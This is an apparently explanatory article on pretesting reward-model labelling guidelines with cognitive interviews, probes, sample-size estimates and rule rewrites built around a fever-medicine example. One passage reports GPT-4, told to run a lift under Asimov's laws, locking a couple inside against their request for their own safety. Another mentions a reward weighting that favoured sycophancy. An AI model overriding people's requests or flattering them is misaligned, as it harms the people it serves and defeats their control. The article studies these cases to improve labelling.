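Scripted probes suit labelling guidelines because people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize they have. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, note that someone who can't understand a question gets stuck, which an interviewer will notice, while someone who misunderstands it answers without hesitation. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "answers at once" may think aloud about the fever medicine pair for several minutes without mentioning the word. Thinking aloud is still useful for finding gaps that nobody anticipated. QRCA Views'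 *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026), an article for qualitative researchers, recommends thinking aloud for complex tasks and says interviewers can combine it with probes.

### Choosing the words, pairs and people

The guideline's writers start by listing everything that raters could interpret in more than one way, including words with several meanings, vague thresholds, missing cases and unranked criteria. Willis advises an expert review before the first interview, because experienced interviewers can often predict where people will have trouble.

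A language model can add to the list. In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025), researchers gave 262 survey questions to two versions of GPT and asked for up to five features of each question that might lead people to interpret it differently. A model asked for problems will usually list some, so its suggestions are only possible problems to test.

The writers then need response pairs on which the possible readings favour different responses. Suppose they suspect that raters comparing answers about a child's fever medicine could take "helpful" to mean answering at once, getting the child the right dose, or reassuring the parent. The table shows which response each reading favours in four invented pairs.

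| Pair | Answers at once | Right dose | Reassures the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight missing: a single dose, or a question about weight | Dose | Question | Unclear |
| Weight given: the correct dose, or a question about weight | Dose | Dose | Unclear |
| Weight missing: a question about weight, or sympathy with no dose | Unclear | Question | Sympathy |
| Weight given: the correct dose, or the same dose with advice to check the bottle's strength | Dose alone | Dose with advice | Unclear |

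The second pair is a control. A rater who prefers a response that asks for a weight the parent has already given may have skimmed the prompt or may like questions for their own sake. Either would change how to interpret their choice on the first pair.

The guideline's writers should interview people from the pool that will do the labelling. If two companies will supply raters, the writers should interview some from each, since the companies may train people differently. They should also include newcomers and experienced raters, who may bring a definition of "helpful" from an earlier project. If a team can't reach any raters, informal interviews with other people are still worthwhile. Willis reports that even trying questions on friends, colleagues and family reveals problems the designer had overlooked.

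### Running the interview

The rater should label the pairs before the interviewer asks anything about them. If the interviewer asks what "helpful" means, the rater learns that the word might be a problem and may label every later pair differently. In the computer experiment described earlier, a hint that definitions might matter made people far more likely to look them up.

In a cognitive interview, the rater should use the real labelling screen and receive the guideline in the usual way. If the project puts its definitions behind a link, the interview should too. The interviewer can say at the start that the session tests the project's materials, not the rater, without naming the word suspected of being ambiguous.

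Probing after every label records the rater's thoughts while they are fresh, but affects the labels that follow. Waiting until the end is more realistic, but Willis warns that people may have forgotten what they were thinking and make up an explanation. A reasonable compromise is to have the rater label all four pairs, which takes a few minutes, and then return to each one with their choice still on the screen. Wu's experiment, in which people defended responses they had rejected, is a good reason to keep the wait short.

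These probes for the first fever medicine pair follow Willis's categories:

| Probe | What it tests |
|---|---|
| How did you arrive at your choice? | The rater's reasoning, before any hints |
| In your own words, what did the guideline ask you to decide? | Understanding of the whole task |
| What did you take "helpful" to mean here? | Understanding of one word |
| Did you look for anything in the guideline that you couldn't find? | Missing rules, and rules the rater forgot |
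| Were you choosing for yourself, for this parent or for someone else? | Whose needs count |
| Did you count Response B's question in its favour, against it or neither? | How the rater treats clarifying questions |
| If the parent had given the child's weight, would your choice have been the same or different? | Whether the missing fact affected the choice |
| How sure are you that the guideline's writers would make the same choice? | Confidence in the reading |

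The open probes come first because the later ones mention clarifying questions and weight, which could influence the rater's answers. The probe about Response B offers every reasonable answer, as Willis recommends. A narrower question such as "Did you mark B down for asking a question?" would suggest that the rater should have.

Two raters might answer the probe about "helpful" like this. Both answers are invented.

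- A rater who chose A: "They asked how much to give, and A tells them. B just asks something back, so they still don't know."
- A rater who chose B: "You can't work out a dose without the weight, so A is guessing. Helpful means the child ends up with the right amount."

The first rater takes "helpful" to mean answering at once, and the second takes it to mean leading to a good outcome. A third might choose B because "chatbots shouldn't give out doses". That label would match the second rater's but for a different reason, and the two would probably disagree once the parent had given the weight. The interviewer can follow up by asking the third rater where that rule came from.

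Willis warns that survey interviewers have to unlearn the habit of rewording a confusing question until the respondent can answer it. Project managers who routinely answer raters' questions may have the same habit. If a rater asks whether "helpful" includes "safe", the interviewer should ask what the rater assumed and write down both the rater's question and the answer.

Willis recommends that interviews last about an hour and that each interviewer conduct no more than three a day. With preparation and notes, each interview takes at least three hours of staff time, so ten take at least 30 hours.

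### Coding the problems and revising the guideline

After the interviews, each interviewer writes comments directly under the sentence of the guideline they concern. The team combines these and codes each problem by the step at which it arose: comprehension, retrieval, judgement or mapping. The step alone doesn't show whether the guideline is at fault, so a second code for the cause is useful. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five causes, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects:

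- Error: the rater didn't follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label.
- Impossibility: the item being labelled doesn't contain enough information.
- Subjectivity: the label depends on the rater's values, beliefs or opinions.
- Identity: the rater is the wrong kind of person for the task, or is a model when the task calls for human preferences.

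The remarks in this table are invented.

| What the rater says | Step | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful means it answers the question." | Comprehension | Ambiguity |
| "I forgot there was a rule about missing facts." | Retrieval | Error |
| "A is quicker and B is safer. I didn't know which mattered more." | Judgement | Ambiguity |
| "I know you want B, but I think parents just want a number." | Judgement | Subjectivity |
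| "It was somewhere between 'slightly better' and 'better'." | Mapping | Ambiguity |

The codes need to be applied carefully. If one rater forgets a rule, that is an error, but if four out of ten forget it, the rule is probably hard to find in the guideline. A clearer guideline could settle the label despite the missing weight, because the rater only has to choose between two responses, not work out the dose. So it is not necessarily a case of impossibility, for which Harvey and colleagues suggest reprocessing or removing the data.

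The writers of a guideline have to agree on its intended reading before they revise it, and interviews sometimes reveal that they never chose one. Willis describes a survey question about how long someone had used a cane or wheelchair. For a person who had used one on and off since 1960, some participants counted all 30 years since the first use, while others counted only the periods of actual use, which totalled ten years. Both readings were reasonable, so the interviewers had to ask the survey's sponsor which figure it wanted. Similarly, if the writers of a labelling guideline disagree about the fever medicine pair, more interviews with raters won't resolve their disagreement.

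The team then tests the revised guideline on new people, because the original raters have spent an hour discussing "helpful" and may now apply the intended reading regardless of the wording. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), a study of psychological defences in supportive conversations, illustrates this problem. In each of four rounds, two annotators labelled ten dialogues, then met to discuss disagreements and update the instructions. Their chance-corrected agreement started at 0.50 and rose by about a third. The instructions may have become clearer, or the annotators may have learned how each other thought. A newcomer working only from the final instructions would have helped to separate these explanations.

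### How many interviews to do

The number of interviews needed depends on how common a problem is and how easily an interviewer can spot it. If a problem affects a share p of raters, and an interview with an affected rater reveals it with chance d, then one interview reveals it with chance pd. The chance that n interviews all miss it is (1 − pd)^n, so the chance of finding it at least once is:

1 − (1 − pd)^n

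Suppose 20% of raters misread "helpful" and an interview reveals half of those misreadings. Each interview then has a probability pd = 0.1 of revealing the problem. The chance that at least one interview reveals it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, with ten interviews and 96% with thirty. The table assumes d = 0.5 throughout.

| Share of raters with the misreading | 5 interviews | 10 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
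|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 43% | 70% | 91% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 12% | 22% | 32% | 53% |

A few interviews are therefore good at finding the misreadings that harm a reward model most. If everyone shares a misreading, five interviews will almost certainly reveal it. In the earlier worked example, a misreading reversed the reward model's ranking once about 43% of raters held it. Ten interviews would have a 91% chance of finding a misreading that common.

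Finding every problem is much harder. If a guideline has five unrelated problems that each affect 20% of raters, ten interviews reveal all five only about 12% of the time, while thirty do so 81% of the time. Teams miss even more if they ignore anything that only one person says, because a problem affecting 20% of raters has just a 26% chance of coming up at least twice in ten interviews. Willis argues that one interview can be enough to establish a problem, for example when it reveals a case that the question plainly doesn't fit.

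Better interviews can reduce the number needed. Finding a 20% problem with 95% certainty takes 29 interviews when d is 0.5 but 16 when d is 0.9. If none of the response pairs brings out the misreading, d may be close to zero and more interviews will hardly help.

Blair and Conrad proposed this formula and tested how the number of problems found grows with the number of interviews. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged each one. Ten interviewers tested the questions on nine people each, using thinking aloud and probes, and the 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller samples of the interviews and counted how many problems appeared in each.

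Five interviews found 47 problems on average, or 22%. Ten found about a third, twenty found half, and fifty found 80%. Serious problems tended to appear sooner, but with 25 interviews about a fifth of the most serious ones still had less than a 50% chance of being found. A typical problem was evidently much harder to find than the 20% misreading in the example. By the formula, finding a third of problems in ten interviews corresponds to a pd of about 0.04, as with a misreading that affects 8% of people and that interviewers catch half the time.

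These results are probably too pessimistic for a labelling guideline. Blair and Conrad's interviewers had to cover 60 faulty questions in about half an hour, and most had little experience with the method. A team testing one instruction can spend the whole interview on a few doubtful words. However, the percentages are shares of the problems found in 90 interviews, and more interviews might have found others.

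The formula also assumes that interviews are independent, which they aren't if one interviewer keeps missing the same thing. As an extreme case, suppose half of interviewers always notice a certain misreading and half never do. If the misreading affects 20% of raters, the chance of finding it is 45% with one interviewer doing ten interviews, but 63% with five interviewers doing two each. Willis similarly prefers three interviewers doing three interviews each to one doing nine.

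Willis suggests 5–10 interviews in a round and as many rounds as time allows, usually up to three or four. A problem that remains in the text throughout three rounds of ten has the same 96% chance of being found as in one round of thirty, and the team can check its revisions in later rounds. But a fault introduced in the second revision can be found only in the last ten interviews.

### Cheaper versions

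A team that can't do many interviews can put written probes into an online pilot, a method survey researchers call web probing. After choosing a response, the rater types an answer to a question such as "What did you take 'helpful' to mean here?" The encyclopedia article *Cognitive Pretesting* lists three advantages: speed, anonymity and the same wording for everyone. But some people skip the probes, and nobody can follow up on a vague answer.

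A large pilot with written probes can detect more misreadings than a few interviews, even if each answer reveals less. Suppose a misreading affects 5% of raters and a written probe reveals it in one in five of them. A pilot with 200 people would have an 87% chance of detecting it at least once, compared with 32% for 15 interviews that reveal it in half of affected raters. A pilot can also give a rough estimate of how common a reading is, which a handful of interviews can't. Showing the probe to a random half of raters would reveal whether it changes their later labels.

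The general reasons raters give for their preferences are a weaker guide to how they applied a guideline than their answers to a specific probe. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons its raters wrote. Factors close to the guideline's criteria came up in 90.1% of the reasons, and style in only 5.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that their advice to focus on substance had worked. But raters who know they should judge substance may leave style out of their reasons even when it influenced them.

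Some teams might instead add a button for "the guideline doesn't settle this". This takes little effort, but a lack of clicks doesn't prove that the guideline is clear, because raters who confidently misread it have no reason to click. Eckman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers who had a "don't know" option chose it.

Another inexpensive method is to use boundary cases as test items. The guideline's writers can put the four fever medicine pairs into a pilot, hide the intended answers, and see which pairs raters get wrong. The mix of items matters more than the overall pass mark. The raters described earlier, who judged research reports, had to match the researchers on 80% of 20 practice pairs. If four of those pairs had depended on one ambiguous word, a rater could have got all four wrong and still passed.

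In a pretest, wrong answers to boundary cases are evidence about the guideline as well as the rater. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which doesn't fix unclear instructions. Wrong answers also don't show how a rater understood the guideline, so a few written probes or short interviews should follow.

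A team can also debrief raters after a small pilot. The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues had individual interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, but only after scoring all 360 AI responses. One of their eight scales, boundaries and ethical disclaimers, covered how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this scale. Another gave 170 responses a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

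The interviews helped explain such gaps, but a pilot of 20 responses would probably have revealed a difference this regular. The researchers could then have asked each psychiatrist what a 2 meant and decided whether to revise the scale. A revision might not have removed the disagreement, but the researchers would have known about it before collecting the other 340 sets of scores. Debriefings should be individual at first, because people in a group may adopt the interpretation of whoever speaks most confidently.

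### How the interviews can mislead

Leading probes can hide a problem with the guideline or create the appearance of one. If the interviewer asks, "Did you notice that the dose depends on the child's weight?", the rater learns what the interviewer considers important. A rater who chose A may now say that B was better, and the interviewer will wrongly conclude that the guideline works. Keeping the original label separate from anything said later limits the damage. Recording the interviews also helps, because a colleague can check whether an interpretation came from the rater or the interviewer.

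Raters may also agree out of politeness or caution. Survey respondents tend to say "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever the content, and raters have an extra reason to do so if the interviewer works for the company that pays them, so "Was the guideline clear?" is a poor probe. Willis suggests telling participants that the interviewer didn't write the questions and won't be hurt by criticism. A developer can make that true by using an interviewer from outside the guideline team, and can promise that the interview won't affect the rater's pay or future work.

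People in an interview probably read more carefully than raters on their two-hundredth pair of the day. Thinking aloud also makes them work harder, because they have to justify each answer. Volunteers tend to be better educated than the people a survey is meant for, and interviewers may be tempted to choose better-educated participants because, as Ackermann and Blair found in 2006, they give more useful reports. Willis argues that if able and attentive people struggle with a question, it will almost certainly cause trouble in the field. But a guideline that passes may still fail with tired raters. The test would be more realistic if participants judged the doubtful pairs after an hour of ordinary labelling.

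Careful reading can also produce false alarms. A rater who spends ten minutes on the word "helpful" may think of meanings that would never occur to anyone working at normal speed. One check is to compare the misreading with the label the rater gave beforehand. If it would have led them to choose the other response, they probably didn't read the guideline that way when labelling.

Finally, the people who analyse the interviews often disagree about what they heard. Blair and Conrad cite studies showing that the method's reliability is "not especially high", whether researchers compare separate samples, separate coders or separate teams testing the same questionnaire. In their own study, three experts rated how often each problem would occur and how badly it would distort answers, and their combined scores had an average correlation of only 0.23. Two coders identified the problems together,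 so the study doesn't show how often they would have disagreed working alone.

A team testing a guideline should have two people code the interviews separately before comparing notes. The coders can start by recording which response in each pair the rater's reading of the guideline would favour. They are more likely to agree on that than on whether a rater seemed confused, and it identifies the misunderstandings that can change a label. Where they still disagree, the team can treat that passage of the guideline as doubtful and test it on more raters.

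## Rewriting the guideline and what each change costs

Before rewording a guideline, a developer has to decide whether raters should apply the developer's standard or give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a guideline prescriptive if raters must apply one stated view, and descriptive if they should give their own. Suppose a guideline's writers used "helpful" to mean "likely to get a child the right dose", but a rater took it to mean "answers at once". If the guideline is prescriptive, that rater's label is an error, and the writers should retrain the rater or clarify the text. If it is descriptive, the label may be a sincere opinion that needs no correction.

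Röttger and colleagues argue that the labels in most datasets neither record a range of opinions nor apply one view consistently. The instruction "Choose the more helpful response" is likely to produce such a dataset.

They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Earlier raters had disagreed about every one of these tweets.

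| What raters saw | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with a link to detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A detailed guideline can evidently get people to apply a shared standard. The experiment measured agreement, though, so it doesn't show that this was the standard the writers intended. It also used single tweets instead of pairs of responses.

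Even when it works, prescribing one reading removes the legitimate differences that Chua and colleagues describe. Any mistake the guideline's writers make also affects every label. If OpenAI's writers had also believed that a US hotline number helps everyone, a clear rule would have made the bias in those labels worse. In return, outsiders can read a prescriptive guideline and object to it.

Descriptive labelling is expensive because it needs many raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the range of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters from the right population, while most preference datasets have only a few per pair. The rest of this section assumes that the developer wants raters to apply one reading of the guideline.

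### Defining the term and rewording the question

In the hate speech experiment, raters who saw the definition on the screen agreed with each other no more than raters giving their own opinions, while raters given a link to the definition agreed far more. This is surprising because people seldom open linked definitions, so showing the definition on the screen should work better.

The wording probably explains much of this. The on-screen definition required hate speech to be abusive and to target a protected group, but "abusive" is about as open to interpretation as "hateful". The raters with the link also had a reason to click, because their question mentioned criteria that weren't on the screen. A short definition helps only if its words are clearer than the word it defines. For example, defining "helpful" as "likely to leave the user with a correct answer they can act on" at least rules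 out a quick guess, while "useful to the user" is no clearer than "helpful".

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how much people's choices shift with changes to what they see, what they learn or what the question says. In their driving game, "better" could mean that a vehicle collected more points on the stretch shown or that it made better decisions. One version added tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, which made it possible to distinguish a third reading based on the points collected plus the vehicle's prospects at the end of the stretch.

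| Change | Intended reading | People (changed, control) | Did choices move towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a number measuring the reading | Points | 39, 42 | Yes |
| | Decisions | 43, 42 | Yes |
| Teach the reading | Points | 10, 10 | Yes |
| | Decisions | 10, 10 | Yes |
| Teach the reading, then switch games | Points | 10, 10 | Yes |
| | Decisions | 10, 10 | No |
| Reword the question | Points | 9, 9 | Slightly |
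| | Decisions | 9, 9 | Not significantly |
| Reword the question, random tunnels | Points and prospects | 10, 10 | Not significantly |
| | Decisions | 10, 10 | Not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" When only the wording changed, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was the only version that significantly shifted choices towards the intended reading. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the vehicle's prospects, but it significantly shifted their choices towards the quality of its decisions. A developer who checks only whether labels changed could mistake this shift for success.

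Showing people a number worked even though the researchers never told them to use it. Nobody has such a number for a chatbot's response, but a developer could show raters a relevant fact, for example that the dose depends on the child's weight.

Teaching takes more effort, and the people who learned to judge decisions before switching games reported more trouble focusing. But the untrained group already judged largely by decisions, so training had less room to make a difference.

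Labels that follow the intended reading of a guideline can still be poor training data. People taught to judge by points did so reliably, but reward models trained on their choices performed comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to the points collected on a short stretch giving too little information about the overall goal. Guideline writers should therefore check that the reading they prescribe covers what the model needs to learn.

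### Ranking criteria that conflict

Ranking one criterion above another settles which response to prefer when the two criteria favour different ones. Legal systems also rank their rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the US Constitution, which places federal law above conflicting state law.

The same paper shows how a strict ranking can go wrong. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying their orders. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and a couple then asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. The ranking was clear, but the laws didn't specify how likely a harm had to be, or whether being locked in a lift counted as one.

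A labelling guideline that always puts accuracy first has a similar problem, because labellers would have to prefer a single correct sentence to a thorough answer with one trivial slip. Writers can limit the rule to errors that matter, but "matter" is vague, so they would also have to add examples of which errors count.

### Splitting one judgement into several

Raters can also answer separate questions, such as whether the facts are right and whether the response includes a necessary clarifying question. A fixed rule then turns their answers into a preference.

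Asking about each criterion separately helps to locate an unclear one. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged responses to legal questions on several criteria. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.998 on whether a response answered or declined, 0.771 on correctness and only 0.379 on faithfulness. A single overall score would have hidden that difference. When the researchers combined the judgements in a fixed order of priority, changing the judges reversed only 1.2% of preferences, so disagreement on one criterion need not change many of the final labels.

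Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, take splitting much further. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and grading notes. Other models score responses on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + ...

The researchers estimated the weights from models' rankings of responses, using the 89 items most relevant to their experiments. A developer can read and change each weight. For example, one model's rankings produced a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. When the researchers changed this weight to a penalty, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user said they liked it.

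In another test, they altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained model, while the rubric-based ones passed on little. The relevant rubric item measured whether a response treated men and women differently, but not which group it favoured, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype.

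Their method of revising items would also suit a labelling guideline. They scored the same responses repeatedly to find items with inconsistent scores, then checked individual responses for items that the grader misapplied every time. They also split any item that combined two behaviours, such as giving feedback that is too harsh and giving feedback that is too soft. A guideline writer could likewise separate "fails to ask for a fact it needs" from "asks for a fact it doesn't need".

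Answering a long list of questions takes time, and no human rater will answer 89 of them about every pair. Overlapping items can also count one fault twice, and behaviour that no item covers stays outside the developer's direct control. The list also doesn't determine how much each item should count. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful and more harmful. According to Buyl and colleagues, adding principles leaves fewer gaps but creates more conflicts.

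### Writing guidance for each prompt

Some projects write criteria for each prompt instead of one definition for all of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), language models described each pair before people labelled it. The description covered the task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge that pair.

Researchers compared three ways of labelling by training a reward model on each set of labels. The starting model averaged 71.0 on public tests. Training on labels from people who saw only the conversation and the responses raised that average by 0.4 points. Labels made with the descriptions raised it by 1.1, and labels made under the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants, raised it by 3.2.

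Each method used a different set of pairs, and the researchers found that the choice of set alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the descriptions could therefore be mostly chance. The full protocol's advantage is too large to be mostly chance, but it comes from better tools as well as better instructions.

Liu and colleagues also relabelled pairs from their human-verified data in several ways and compared the results with the original labels.

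| Who relabelled the pairs | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI help raised people's agreement by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs, perhaps because tools are better at checking facts than at settling matters of taste. Examples of similar past decisions helped with both. But the original labels came from people who had used the protocol and its tools, so the comparison favours methods that resemble the protocol.

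The protocol was slow and selective. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide, such as two differently worded requests for clarification in reply to a vague prompt. But a reward model needs some pairs like that to learn which clarifying questions are better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol trades flexibility for consistency and may miss minority preferences.

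Criteria for individual prompts can be unclear too. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 23% of its samples because the written criteria were too vague or too specific. It dropped another 15% because annotators couldn't agree.

### Adding a tie or "cannot tell" option

A rater who has to choose between two equally good responses will pick one for some unimportant reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let raters answer "about the same", but still found "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use for testing and kept only the "much better" ones. This gave a clearer signal but removed the close pairs from the test data, where a guideline matters most.

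"About the same" and "I can't tell" need separate buttons because they mean different things in training. Developers can record a tie as half a vote for each response, which makes the penalty for the pair smallest when the two scores are equal. Suppose four of ten raters choose the clarifying question in the fever medicine pair, one chooses the single dose and five can't tell. If the developer leaves out the five, the question wins 80% of the remaining votes and leads by 1.39 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the developer counts them as ties, which treats their confusion as evidence that the responses are equally good, the question's share falls to 65% and its lead to 0.62.

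Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left "can't tell" answers out of their analysis. A developer should also leave them out of training, but send the pairs that received them to the people who write the guideline. The drawback of offering this option is that tired raters can use it to avoid a hard decision.

### Giving examples on both sides of a boundary

Examples show where a rule stops applying, but people may copy the examples' incidental features. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of test questions that workers wrote after reading examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples for a dataset shared one pattern of words, which also appeared in 60.5% of the questions workers wrote.

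The researchers also had ten graduate students write questions, with and without examples in the instructions. For a task about how long events last, 68% of questions used the phrase "how long" when the instructions included examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. For a task about working out who or what a word refers to, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without.

These people were writing questions, not choosing between responses, so the figures don't apply to preference labels. But the risk is similar. If all of a guideline's examples of good clarifying questions are about medicine, raters may reward questions about medicine and penalise equally necessary ones about tax.

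Adding examples isn't enough, because workers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each worker a different random selection. This suits a project collecting varied questions. With a prescriptive guideline, it could teach different raters different boundaries, so all raters should see the examples that define the rule, and only the additional examples should vary between raters.

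The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in a single fact. Anthropic's dog-and-cat example, for instance, needed a matching example in which the answer did depend on the missing fact.

### The fever medicine guideline, before and after

The original guideline was a single sentence:

> Choose the more helpful response.

This version combines the repairs and states when a question or a hedge makes a response better:

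> **Which response is more likely to leave this user with a correct answer they can act on?**
>
> Judge for the person who wrote the prompt, not for yourself. It's fine if the user needs one more message to get there.
>
> Apply these rules in order, moving to the next only if the responses tie:
>
> 1. **Harm.** Reject a response that could seriously harm someone who followed it.
> 2. **Correctness.** Prefer the response with fewer errors that would change what the user does.
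> 3. **Effort.** Prefer the response that takes less of the user's time, including any extra messages.
>
> **Questions.** Asking for a fact beats answering without it if the prompt leaves the fact out, the answer depends on it, and a short answer can't cover the likely possibilities. Any other question counts against a response.
>
> **Hedging.** A hedge counts in a response's favour if the point is in doubt and the response states what is uncertain. It counts against a response if the point is well established.
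>
> **Examples**
>
> - A parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. Asking for the weight beats stating one dose.
> - The parent gives the weight. The correct dose beats asking for the weight again.
> - Someone asks how long to boil an egg. Times for soft and hard eggs beat asking which they want.
> - Someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. "100°C" beats "I think it may be about 100°C".
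> - Someone asks if it will rain at their wedding in three months. "Nobody can forecast that yet, but May is usually dry there" beats "No".
>
> **Your answer:** A, B, about equally good, or the guideline doesn't settle this (say which part).

The new text is nearly 300 words long, so nobody will reread it for every pair. The question at the top and the rule on questions should stay on the screen, with the rest one click away. Because the new text specifies which response to prefer, a developer can't use it to test how people understood the old version. Even with the new text, questions would be easier to judge if raters also labelled the next exchange.

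Suppose the parent adds, "Just the number, please, no questions," and still doesn't give the child's weight. A rater might choose the response that gives a single dose, since raters are supposed to judge for the person who wrote the prompt. But the rule on harm comes first, and one dose for a child of unknown weight could be dangerous, so asking for the weight is still the better response under the guideline.

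It does worse when little is at stake. A user writes, "Quick, no questions: what can I cook with chicken and rice?" One response gives a recipe, and the other asks whether the user likes spicy food. The rule on effort favours the recipe. The rule on questions favours asking, because the best dish depends on the user's taste and a short answer can't cover every taste. The guideline doesn't say which rule wins, so the rewrite has introduced the kind of unranked conflict it was supposed to remove. A better rule would be:

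> **Questions.** If the prompt leaves out a fact and a wrong guess would be worse for the user than the delay, asking for the fact is better than answering without it. If the user has said not to ask questions, an answer is better unless a wrong guess could cause serious harm. This rule comes before Effort.

The other likely failure is a needless question. The second example covers a response that asks for the child's weight when the parent has already given it. But if the response asks for the child's age, a rater without medical knowledge can't tell whether the question is necessary, since only some medicines have a minimum age. Rewording the rule won't supply that knowledge. The developer could let raters read the medicine's leaflet or have a clinician add a note to the prompt listing the facts the dose depends on. A note would make the labels more consistent, but any mistake in it would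 affect every label for that prompt.

### How far rewriting can go

The recipe example supports a more general argument. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles determines its own application. A clear principle can still leave open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how much weight to give it against other principles. If a rule is added to settle those points, someone has to interpret that rule too. The revised rule on questions, for example, depends on what counts as "serious harm".

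Razeghi supports the argument with Buyl and colleagues' counts of conflict and indifference, but the principles they used came from another project, so the counts don't show how much a guideline written for its own data would leave to judgement. The hate speech experiment suggests that this amount varies a great deal, since detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. The argument gives good reason to think that some judgement will always remain, but not that there will be a lot of it or that rewriting is futile.

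Writers can therefore stop adding rules once the remaining doubtful cases are rare or unimportant. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* points out that lawmakers sometimes leave language open on purpose, because a broad standard adapts better to cases nobody foresaw. In a labelling guideline, the question at the top can serve as the broad standard for unusual prompts, while detailed rules cover common ones.

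For cases that still require judgement, Razeghi recommends recording the reasons for each decision and letting others review it, as courts do. A labelling team could keep a dated log of hard pairs, with the ruling and reason for each, and show raters the logged pairs most similar to the one they are labelling. Liu and colleagues' results with similar past decisions suggest this could help. But the log will grow into another long text, and raters may repeat a bad early ruling on later pairs unless someone can overturn it.

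Razeghi also points out that judgements of fixed responses can't show how often a model will ask a question when it writes its own responses. If a model's responses overlap by only 70% with those in a dataset, the failure rates measured on the two can differ by up to 30 percentage points. Even if raters gave the intended label on every fever medicine pair, the trained model might still ask too many or too few questions. After changing a guideline, a developer should check the trained model's responses as well as the new labels.

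## Whether pretesting improves the labels

No published experiment appears to have tested whether pretesting a guideline improves preference labels. Eckman and colleagues, who recommend pretesting, knew of no research on whether clearer wording produces better labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cognitive interviews but didn't try them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) recommends clear rubrics even for expert raters, who also take shortcuts when they judge citations. It doesn't compare labels made with and without such rubrics.

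The ideal study would compare labels made under a pretested guideline with labels made under an untested one, and score both against what the guideline's writers meant. Existing studies do only part of this. The most closely related evidence comes from other kinds of labelling, followed by surveys.

### Experiments in crowdsourced labelling

The closest match is *Prototype Tasks* (Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues, 2017), an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The researchers recruited seven people who had posted such tasks before. Each wrote instructions for three tasks: sorting websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, finding answers to search queries on web pages, and summarising a video. A few workers tried each task and commented on it, and the seven then revised their instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned workers to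 the original or the revised version.

The writers compared the two sets of results without knowing which was which, and preferred those from the revised version 51 times to 31. That difference is statistically significant if all 82 verdicts are independent, but they came from only seven people. A correlation of just 0.03 between verdicts from the same person would mean the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. Gaikwad and colleagues also didn't report how many of the workers' answers were correct.

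Nearly half of the workers' comments (49%) were about the screen and its accessibility, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing awkward forms. Comments like these are also unlikely to expose a misreading, because a worker who has misread an instruction usually doesn't know it.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) measured label accuracy. The researchers asked workers to search the web for images that would be hard to label under a short instruction such as "Is there a dog in this image?" They then decided how to label some of the hard cases and added those decisions to the instructions. Other workers labelled images under different versions of the instructions, with nine workers for each version of each task.

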